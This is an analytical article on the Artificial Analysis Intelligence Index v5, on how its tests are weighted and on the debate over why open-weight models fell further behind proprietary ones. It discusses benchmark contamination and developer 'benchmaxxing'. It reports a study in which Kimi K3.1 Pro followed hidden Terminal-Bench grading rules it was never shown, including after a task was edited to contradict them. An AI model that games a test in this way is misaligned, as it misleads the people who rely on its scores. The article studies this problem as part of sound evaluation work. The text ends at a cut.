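# The gap between proprietary and open-weight AI models in Intelligence Index v5

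## What the index measures and what changed in October 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It combines each model's results on several tests into one number out of 100. The firm that publishes it, Artificial Analysis, uses its front page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, to compare models and the companies that host them on quality, price, output speed and latency, for people choosing between them.

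On 27 October 2026, the firm moved the index from v4.3 to v5. The best open-weight model trailed the best proprietary model by 3 points on v4.3 and by 12 points on v5.

Training gives a language model billions of numerical settings, called parameters or weights, and whoever has them can run the model. A proprietary model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, though the code and training data may stay secret. But few people own machines that could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model in the 12-point comparison, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

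In its methodology, Artificial Analysis calls the index a synthesis of a model's overall intelligence and says it is confident that no other metric measures this better, which is a large claim for an average of nine tests. The firm also says the index may not apply to every use. The tests are mostly in English and mostly text. Some include images for models that accept them, but the firm measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately.

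### How nine tests become one number

The index is a weighted average of scores on nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge count for 25% each, divided unevenly among the tests.

| Area (25% each) | Component test | Weight | What the model has to do | Private test? | Change from v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produce the files that a multi-week business project calls for, working from thousands of source documents | Yes | Kept |
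| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out office workflows across simulated apps such as Gmail and Salesforce | Yes | Kept |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents | No | Kept, at half the weight |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change a real open-source project well enough that its maintainer would accept the change | Yes | Added |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete jobs in software, system administration, data and security by typing commands | No | Kept |
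| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Carry out research workflows from five groups of sciences by typing commands | No | Added |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | Yes | Upgraded |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer 3,000 factual questions, and decline to answer instead of guessing | Yes | Upgraded |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 very hard academic questions without tools | No | Upgraded |

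A private test has questions or answers that the public and model developers cannot see. Public questions tend to spread across the internet and into training data. This is called contamination, and it lets a model score well without being more capable. Private tests carry 60% of the weight in v5.

Agentic tasks also carry 60% of the weight, though the two groups of tests are not identical. In an agentic task, a model works through many steps with tools, such as a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), instead of giving a single reply. Software called a harness gives the model its tools, returns the result of each step and ends the run at a set limit. The limit is 50 turns in AutomationBench-AA, 500 in AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 1,000 in Terminal-Bench-Science. CritPt is a borderline case because it consists of physics questions, but the model can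 use a Python sandbox to work on them. GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond are plain question answering.

Much of the scoring is all or nothing. A Terminal-Bench task counts only if the model's work passes every check. In FrontierCode, an attempt that fails any "blocking" check scores zero. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for objectives completed, but removes that credit if the model breaks a guardrail, a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. GDP.pdf has 1,275 grading criteria across 100 tasks, about 13 each, and an attempt counts only if it meets all the criteria for its task. The best model manages that 33% of the time. This strictness is probably a large part of why the top score on the whole index is only 58.

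AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, counts for 10% of the total. The non-hallucination rate, which rewards a response of "I don't know" over a made-up answer, counts for 5%.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which has to be converted for the index. AI judges check each model's files against a list of requirements and compare them in pairs with other models' files for quality of analysis and presentation. Together, these judgments determine the rating. As in chess, the difference between two Elo ratings reflects how often one side would beat the other. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads this test with a rating of 1,812, which converts to 0.656 and adds 9.8 of a possible 15 points to its index score. Another 100 Elo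 points would add 0.75 to a model's index score.

For tests scored as percentages, a ten-point gain raises the index by 1.5 points if the test has 15% of the weight and by 0.5 points if it has 5%.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, breaks the index down into its four areas. For the French model Mistral Large 4, he gets 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge. These average 26.05, and the official score is 26. The two will not always match this closely, because the firm behind the index freezes the Elo rating it uses in the official score, while the published rating can change afterwards. The overall score doesn't show that the model scored about three times as high in knowledge work as in science.

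### What came in and what went out

Artificial Analysis had been introducing parts of v5 since September. On 4 September it launched v4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models scored so high that it no longer separated them. Artificial Analysis (2026) said the frontier was moving too fast to wait for the full release, and that it wanted harder, more realistic tasks and more private ones "to prevent gaming". Three days later, v4.3 replaced an older terminal test with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a banking test with AutomationBench-AA.

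The October release made the remaining changes, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described in the launch announcement. It added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science to the index. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, and version 2.0 was published on the day of the launch. Its 132 tasks are private. Researchers at Stanford University developed Terminal-Bench-Science with the team behind Terminal-Bench, and its 70 tasks are public.

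Three tests stayed in upgraded form:

- HLE-Diamond replaces Humanity's Last Exam, a large public collection of expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, which made the original, cleaned it up and cut it to 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions.
- CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, and the index uses 40 of them. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Models also now have a tool for running code.
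- AA-Omniscience v1.1 has half as many questions as its predecessor. The firm took out questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had once published, repaired faulty ones and wrote some new ones. Scores on the test's own scale fell by 2 points on average, so this change was mild.

AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0 remained in the index unchanged. The index dropped three tests: GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI had made public; SciCode, which covers scientific programming; and AA-LCR, which covers reasoning over long texts.

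Comparing v5 with the table of weights that Artificial Analysis published with v4.3 shows how much of the index changed. The three tests that were removed had carried 25% of the weight, and GDP.pdf's share fell from 10% to 5%. The freed 30% was split equally between the two new tests. The upgraded tests still account for 35%, and the four kept tests account for the remaining 35%. So 65% of v5 by weight is new or revised. The four kept tests were also recent, having joined the index in the first week of September.

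The private share of the index rose from 40% in v4.2 to 45% in v4.3, and then to 60% solely because of FrontierCode. The agentic share also rose, from 40% to 60%, because both new tests are agentic and GDPval-AA was the only agentic test removed.

### The scores on launch day

Most current models have an effort setting, typically running from low to max, that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. This setting greatly affects v5 scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max, at about ten times the cost per task. The firm's headline comparisons use high settings. Where a model's name includes a setting, the scores below are for max effort, except for Gemini 4 Argon, which ran at high.

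| Model | Developer | Type | Score on v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Proprietary | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Proprietary | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Proprietary | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Proprietary | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight, but weights not yet out | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Proprietary | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | Open-weight | 32 |
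| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 32 |

The table is a selection. Anthropic and OpenAI between them held the top five places, with Gemini 4 Argon sixth.

The headline gap of 12 points separates Claude Opus 5.5 from Kimi K3.1 Pro. On launch day, nobody outside Moonshot could download Kimi yet, and Opus led the best models that people could download by 26 points. Haiku, Anthropic's line of small and cheap models, also scored higher than those downloadable models.

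### Where the 3 points came from

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made Kimi K3.1 Pro available to users on Friday 23 October, four days before v5 came out. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company presented it as its most capable open-weight model, with the weights to follow by 4 November. Artificial Analysis tested the model on the version of the index then in use (v4.3.2, a patch of v4.3) and gave it 55. The score is on Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page, which at that point still labelled the model "Proprietary model" because the firm bases the label on whether the weights are available.

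The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted the same day that only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, scored higher than Kimi, and that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were all behind it at 53. By Willison's account, no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had come so close to the top before. The firm's page ranked Kimi fourth, but it lists different effort settings of a model as separate entries, so Opus 5.5 probably filled more than one of the places above. At VentureBeat, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected Kimi to become the world's top open-weight model as soon as Moonshot released the weights.

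The 3-point gap (58 minus 55) lasted from a Friday to the following Tuesday and was not typical of v4.3. When that version launched on 7 September, the two leading proprietary models scored 53 and the third-best open-weight model scored 42, so the gap was at most 11 points. Opus 5.5 raised the top score to 58 later that month. A single new model then produced the near-tie four days before v5 undid it. The change from 3 to 12 points therefore does not mark the end of a long period in which open-weight models had kept level.

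Claude Opus 5.5 has the same score on both versions. Its page from before the change, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, has it at 58, and it opened v5 at 58. Kimi went from 55 to 46. Those 9 points are the whole of the widening. (All of these are rounded figures, so each gap could be up to a point larger or smaller than it looks.)

Kimi's score fell over that weekend because the index changed, not because the model got worse. Each version of the index has its own scale, because a score is an average over that version's tests, and the same model scores lower on harder tests. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, scored 63 on v4.1.1 in early August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 51 on v4.3 a month later. When v4.0 arrived in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to about 50, as VentureBeat reported. Opus 5.5's score of 58 on both v4.3 and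 v5 is a coincidence and does not mean that the two versions are equally hard.

With some care, readers can still compare models' relative standings across versions, and the change of tests altered those standings. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 53 to 50. Kimi went from 2 points ahead of Astra to 11 behind. Tests that were simply harder for every model would not have reversed that order, so something in the new mix suits some models much better than others.

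The numbers have barely changed since. Moonshot posted the weights on 4 November, as promised. The index has had two small patches, and Artificial Analysis still lists nine tests at v5.0.2. On 4 December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put Kimi's score at 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leading proprietary models.

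## The view that the old tests hid the gap

Supporters of v5 think the 12-point gap existed before October and that the old tests hid it. They say Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 3 points of the top on those tests because developers can train for tests they can see and because easy tests don't separate strong models. 杨 (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that v5 removed the inflation from scores developers had built up on public questions and did not make open models worse overnight. Pearl (2026), in Gizmodo's *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, presented the release as a major blow to Kimi, which lost the fourth place it had held for a few days.

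Artificial Analysis reported the wider gap without naming a cause, and its reasons for changing the tests apply to every developer, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The firm's reasons, from v4.2 to v5

The firm began removing old tests with v4.0 in January 2026. It dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat.

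In v4.2, on 4 September, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests from 20% to 40%, writing that this "reduces the ability for labs to game evaluations". It also retired GPQA Diamond as saturated, though it still called the test exceptional. The firm had held such changes back to keep the index stable through several big launches.

When Artificial Analysis released v4.3 on 7 September, it repeated both reasons and stressed a third, which was to bring the index closer to real-world problem solving. AutomationBench-AA served all three. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, publishes the underlying test but keeps 657 tasks private, and Artificial Analysis uses only those. Terminal-Bench 4.0 had meanwhile removed saturated tasks and repaired others. It also adjusted time and memory limits so that fewer runs failed for reasons that had little to do with ability.

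Artificial Analysis extended the same reasoning in its v5 announcement, writing that FrontierCode's tasks "stay private to avoid contamination". The three tests it removed from the index in October all had public questions.

### How a public test can inflate a score

A language model learns by predicting text, and developers gather much of that text from the public internet. Once someone posts a test online, other people copy its questions into datasets, code repositories and forum threads, where a developer's filters may miss them. If a question and its answer appear often enough in the training data, the model can produce the answer from memory. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), a position paper, describes this as nearly inevitable at the current scale of training data and cites contamination levels of up to 45% on commonly used tests.

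An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of the size of the effect. The researchers trained one copy of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus about 3,700 that repeated the questions of six tests three times over. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on the tests and the contaminated copy 53.3%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the clean copy scored 21.7% and the contaminated copy 40.0%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2% on the six tests, so adding a few thousand leaked examples produced more than half the improvement that came from using eighty times as much clean data.

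Developers can also raise a score without training on the test's questions. They can train the model on thousands of similar tasks they generate, teach it the expected answer format and work out what the grader rewards. If they rerun the test after each change and keep the version that scores best, they also select for luck on the test's questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of tuning "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for cases where test examples enter the training data.

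The line between tuning and ordinary practice isn't sharp. A model that has trained on thousands of terminal tasks may really be better at working in a terminal. Tuning misleads when the gain disappears after a slight change to the task. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert sees why developers are tempted to tune. His *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) argues that raising a score is expensive, but that it is much clearer how to do that than how to design a meaningful test.

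A private test closes the first route almost completely, because a web crawler can't collect questions that nobody has posted. If the tester withholds only the answers, a developer can still study the questions but has to work out the answers first. Some risk remains with proprietary models, because the tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers, whereas an open-weight model can run on the tester's own machines.

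Tuning is harder to block. A developer can't rerun a private test after every change or look up what its grader checks. But developers can practise on the sample of AA-Briefcase that Artificial Analysis publishes, and on a public subset of AA-Omniscience that it has calibrated to give results consistent with the private set.

Public tests quickly become less useful. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, in August 2024 and stopped using it eighteen months later. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leaks into training data as the reasons, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later reported that leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise may be real progress, but it's impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

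### How an easy test can shrink a gap

Saturation can hide a gap between models even if no questions leaked and no model was tuned to the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Two models get 886 of them right, and the other 114 are hard. The first model solves 34 of the hard questions and the second solves 68, so their scores are 92% and 95%. Someone then writes a new test using only questions as hard as those 114. The first model scores 30% and the second 60%. The gap has grown from 3 points to 30, although neither model has changed. If the new test replaces the old one in an index and has the same 10% weight, its contribution to the gap in the index rises from 0.3 points to 3.

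Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (June 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, only 3 points more than its predecessor. On the physics test CritPt it scored 21%, a gain of 16 points. Anyone looking only at GPQA Diamond would have missed most of the improvement and had little idea how much the model still had to improve.

Intelligence Index v5 leaves out CritPt's 30 easiest questions, which widens gaps by simple arithmetic. If two models both solve those 30, the gap between their scores on the remaining 40 questions is 1.75 times the gap on all 70.

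Longer tasks can have a similar effect. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it will manage this 13% of the time. A one-point difference on a single step becomes a 24-point difference on the whole job. (This exaggerates somewhat, because a good agent notices some of its mistakes and fixes them.)

Length is only part of what makes real work hard. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) argues that most coding tests give the model a careful specification, while people at work tend to leave things unsaid. Its example of a careful specification is a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a faster version of a software library. The prompt lists what to cover and what to leave out, and requires the result to run at least 5,000 times faster. A FrontierCode prompt, by contrast, might mention a bug in one place and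 leave the model to find the same bug in nearby code.

Cognition also published scores for the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, alongside those for 2.0. A selection follows, with each model at its best effort setting.

| Model | Type | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points behind Opus 5.5, on 1.1 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Proprietary | 54.6% | 45.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | 53.3% | 42.8% | 1.3 → 2.7 |
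| Grok 4.7 | Proprietary | 47.6% | 28.6% | 7.0 → 16.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Proprietary | 47.5% | 26.3% | 7.1 → 19.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 43.9% | 19.3% | 10.7 → 26.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 44.2% | 17.7% | 10.4 → 27.8 |

Because FrontierCode is a private test, this is good evidence that a more demanding test can widen gaps without contamination. The newer version has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average. Open-weight models lost the most ground, but Grok and Gemini also fell far behind Opus. The test separates Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from nearly all others.

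No model was near 100% on FrontierCode 1.1, so a test can bunch models together well before it looks saturated.

### Scores on fresh and altered tests

If models' scores depend partly on memorization, they should fall on new questions of the same difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports the classic experiment of this kind. It concerned GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The top models scored over 95% on GSM8K by 2024. Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 new problems, which they called GSM1k.

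The new problems were written with unusual care to match the difficulty of the old ones in GSM8K. They needed about as many steps and had answers of similar size. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two early models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

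Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on the new problems, while GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, though the relationship was loose.

This looks like the pattern that v5's supporters describe, in which open-weight models rely on memory and proprietary ones don't need to. Mistral Large, a proprietary model, was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubted that the company had protected only that model's training data, and thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, the drops depended on how strong the models were, and open-weight models showed them because they tended to be weaker.

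School arithmetic is easy for today's leading models, and more recent work has altered harder tasks. For MaxxBench, Lo and Lo took 89 programming tasks from an existing test, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the solutions and checks to match. One kind of change only required lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues then ran two open-weight models on both sets with the same harness. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. But the comparison included no proprietary model, so Claude or GPT might have fallen just as far. Some of the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

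The most direct evidence against Kimi comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is part of the index. Its tasks are public, but the model doesn't see the checks while it works. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task doesn't give any vocal ranges, but when the researchers got Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden checks use.

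Textbooks give standard ranges for choir voices, so on its own that example is weaker than it looks. The overall counts are harder to dismiss:

- During normal work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden checks on 9 of 63 tasks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1.
- When the researchers steered the models into listing their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

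An AI judge counted these cases, so some may be good guesses. But Schaeffer and Räuker, whose study Qin and colleagues were repeating, also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi still followed the hidden rule.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the only test in v5 that Kimi leads, with 67%. If Kimi had failed every task on which it stated a hidden rule during normal work, its index score would be at most about 1.4 points lower. The test had the same 10% weight in v4.3, so Kimi kept any advantage it had gained from the leak before October. The leak therefore can't explain why the gap widened.

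Open-weight developers also differ greatly. Qin and colleagues examined four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. In one case it copied a spelling mistake.

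| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced (short programming tasks) | GSM8K problems reproduced | Average over 20 tests | Average with every reproduced example marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

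The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last. This is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those problems without having seen them before. DeepSeek and Tencent show little contamination, although their models may have seen questions that they didn't reproduce in this test. The results vary too much between models to support the general claim that open-weight models are contaminated.

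Proprietary models can also recite test answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that OpenAI got three proprietary models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) to recite some of SWE-bench Verified's original fixes. No study here compares current open-weight and proprietary flagships on the same altered tests, which is the evidence the argument needs most.

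### Why a lower score does not prove contamination

Kimi's score may have fallen from 55 to 46 because leaks had inflated the old score, because the new tests are harder, or because they measure something Kimi does less well. Zhang and colleagues could separate these explanations with GSM1k because they had matched its difficulty to the old test's. The new tests in v5 are deliberately harder, so the fall in Kimi's score doesn't show which explanation is right.

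Leaks seem to explain only a small part of the fall, based on what is known about v5. If they were the main cause, FrontierCode would have to account for most of the fall, because it is the only private test that v5 added. But the gap between Kimi and the leader is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. The clean-up of AA-Omniscience also lowered the median model's score by only 0.6 points, and the drop should have been bigger if models had been relying on the once-public questions.

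Even a private test may not cleanly separate memory from skill. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a suite of English-French models, some of which the developers deliberately trained on test questions. Those models also improved on some held-out tests, by as much as 17 points on one. So a contaminated model can keep part of its advantage on questions it has never seen.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. If Kimi and Opus each had two such scores on tests of equal difficulty, readers could see how much leaks had raised each model's score.

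The argument from saturation and difficulty holds up much better. It doesn't require anyone to have cheated, and the two versions of FrontierCode show the effect directly. But it is also more modest, and "hid" is a strong word for what the easier test did. In the example with 1,000 questions, the 3-point and 30-point gaps are both correct, and which one matters depends on how much of a user's work is hard.

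Some new tests show almost no gap. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about video in conditions such as fog and snow, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.8% and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 85.4%, ahead of two newer proprietary models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Scores that high may understate the difference between models. This is less of a concern in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the ways scientific papers misrepresent their sources. On the measure that gives rare and common kinds of error equal weight, the open-weight Qwen-3.5 scored 60.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.1. GPT-6.1 Sol is 9 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on v5, but it may have had no lead on this test because sorting citations is so different from a 500-turn coding job.

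## The view that the new index penalises open-weight models

Someone at Moonshot could conclude from October's events that Artificial Analysis's choice of new tests created the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 3 points of the top, Artificial Analysis picked the new tests, and four days later Kimi was 12 points behind.

Criticism in the press has been milder. Souissi (2026) argues in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, published in the French trade magazine Le Monde Informatique, that one ranking is no longer enough, partly because OpenAI's models do better on standardised tests than when people vote for the answer they prefer. On DoNews, 杨 welcomed the private tests. The harsher arguments against v5 are mostly inferences from how the firm builds and runs the index, and they deserve an answer even if no developer has made them.

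The complaint that Artificial Analysis applies different rules to open-weight models appears to be wrong. Every model gets the same nine tests, weighted the same way, and *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's account of its methods, says the approach "emphasizes fairness". It is harder to dismiss the complaint that common rules can still favour one side, just as a school can give every pupil the same exam and still decide who comes top by choosing the subjects.

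The timing is less suspicious than it looks, because on 4 September, seven weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis wrote that it had been building parts of v5 for months and had already begun shifting weight to private tests. The firm may still have seen Kimi's results before it settled the index's final weighting. It could rule this out next time by publishing the weighting before it runs the models.

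Artificial Analysis also chose the headline more favourable to open-weight models. Its announcement led with a gap of 12 points, which counted Kimi as open-weight. Under the firm's own labelling rule, Kimi was proprietary on launch day, and the gap was 26 points.

### Nine tests out of twenty-two

Besides the nine tests in v5, Artificial Analysis describes 13 other current evaluations that don't count towards the index. They include tests of legal work, medical questions, instruction following, IT operations and languages other than English, as well as GDPval-AA, which left the index in October. Artificial Analysis could have chosen a different set of tests, or weighted the four areas differently instead of giving each 25%.

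That choice affects the result. An index with a large Chinese-language component might suit Kimi better, and one with more weight on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test Kimi leads, certainly would. But removing the gap would take a lot of reweighting. HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, the tests on which Kimi is furthest behind, together carry 25% of the weight. If the firm moved all of that to Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gap between Kimi and Claude Opus 5.5 would shrink by about 7 points, or somewhat more if Opus is well behind Kimi on that test. Kimi would probably still trail, even with Terminal-Bench 4.0 making up 35% of the index.

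Choosing a test's questions according to which models can answer them can also tilt the results, though more subtly. Artificial Analysis chose questions this way for CritPt when it left out the 30 physics questions that seven frontier models always solved. The announcement doesn't name the seven. If most of them were proprietary, the filter partly works against proprietary models, because it removes questions they always solved.

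Suppose one of the seven solves 28 of the 40 questions that remain, and an open-weight model outside the seven solves 18. Their scores on the subset are 70% and 45%, a gap of 25 points. What the gap was before the filter depends on the 30 easy questions:

- If the open-weight model solved all 30, the scores on the full test were 83% and 69%. The filter widened a 14-point gap to 25.
- If it solved only 24 of them, the scores were 83% and 60%. The filter widened a 23-point gap to 25, which hardly matters.

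Dropping the easy questions removes 30 certain successes from each of the seven models' results. It also removes any failures on those questions by models outside the group. The firm runs the full set of 70 as a separate evaluation, so comparing each model's two scores would show how much the filter changed the gap.

The record since January doesn't look like that of an index rigged against open-weight models. After the overhaul that produced v4.0, GPT-5.2 led with 51 and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, had 42, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By the end of April the gap was 6 points, with GPT-5.5 at 60 and two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, at 54, as Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports. Open-weight developers can do well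 on this firm's tests. (They may have caught up in ability or learned what the tests reward, and the scores fit both explanations.)

The new mix didn't favour all proprietary models either. Gemini 4 Argon lost 3 points in the switch to v5. Within two weeks, Google took first place with another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Souissi lists at 60, one point ahead of Opus 5.5 and 14 ahead of Kimi. A developer whose model lost points at launch could therefore still lead the index soon afterwards with a new one, and in principle Moonshot could too.

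### What outsiders can check

Private tests make it harder for developers to game the index and for everyone else to find mistakes in it. When a test is public, people who doubt a result can read the question, run the grader and complain. OpenAI could identify flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could inspect them. If a FrontierCode check wrongly rejects a sound solution, the developer that loses points may never find out.

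This affects most of the index, including AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis wrote itself. The AI judges in AA-Briefcase might give higher scores to writing that resembles their own, and outsiders can't check this because the files are private.

The secrecy applies to Anthropic as much as to Moonshot, so it doesn't amount to bias by itself. But it means outsiders have to take the absence of bias partly on trust, so Artificial Analysis should say who pays it. DeepLearning.AI discloses in its article that its founder, Andrew Ng, has an investment in Artificial Analysis. That one investment is little evidence of whether the firm favours either side, and a list of the model developers that buy its services would be more useful.

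Outsiders who can afford the computing can still rerun the public tests that make up the other 40% of the index, including the two on which Kimi is furthest behind. If they ran Kimi and Opus on the public subset of AA-Omniscience and got a much smaller gap than the firm reports, that would be a reason to suspect the private set.

Cognition and Artificial Analysis have both run models on FrontierCode, which allows a different kind of partial check. Artificial Analysis, using its own harness, got 46% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42% for GPT-6 Astra and 25.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, all within a point of Cognition's figures. This agreement makes a gross error in running the test unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the tasks are fair. The two firms' results differ much more for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for which Cognition reported 19.3% and Artificial Analysis 28%, but they may not have tested the same build.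 If Artificial Analysis's harness explains part of that difference, it raised the open-weight model's score.

The results on FrontierCode, the one private test that v5 added, also count against the idea that secrecy hurts open-weight models in particular. Two open-weight models did about as well as Gemini 4 Argon, Google's best model at the time. DeepSeek beat it with 28%, and 杨 gives 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 25.2% for the proprietary GPT-6 Luna. All four models are far behind Opus.

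### Private questions on a developer's servers

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see the questions in a private test. In an agentic task, it can also see every command the model issues and the contents of every file the model opens, and could use these to reconstruct much of the task. It wouldn't see the hidden checks or the reference solution, but an expert could write a solution, and the developer could train its next model on it.

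A company that publishes its model's weights may never see the test questions, because testers can run the model on their own machines. This favours proprietary developers, who see the questions again each time testers evaluate a new release.

Developers' terms for business customers commonly rule out training on customers' data by default, and some customers can arrange for the developer not to store it at all. An outsider can't verify either promise. Artificial Analysis could help most by publishing a list of which developers received each private test's questions, and on what terms.

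Exposure probably doesn't explain much of the 12 points. Kimi's weights weren't available when v5 came out, so the firm had to reach it through a hosted service as well. If Moonshot ran that service, it could have seen the tasks just as Anthropic could. Cognition published FrontierCode 2.0 on launch day, weeks after Opus 5.5 came out. Anthropic can't have trained that model on new tasks it hadn't received, although it may have seen any tasks that carried over from the version Cognition released in June.

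If a developer got its model to solve 13 more of FrontierCode's 132 tasks, the model's index score would rise by about 1.5 points. That is enough to swap first and second place, but much smaller than the headline gap between proprietary and open-weight models.

AA-Omniscience is easier to game. Its questions are short and factual, so anyone who had them could look up the answers, and Artificial Analysis has been sending versions of them to developers since at least January. A model that learned 300 of the 3,000 answers would gain 10 points of accuracy, which would add one point to its index score. Its non-hallucination rate would probably rise slightly too. The firm limits these gains by replacing questions, since knowing the answers to retired questions doesn't raise a model's score.

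### When a leaderboard's rules did favour one side

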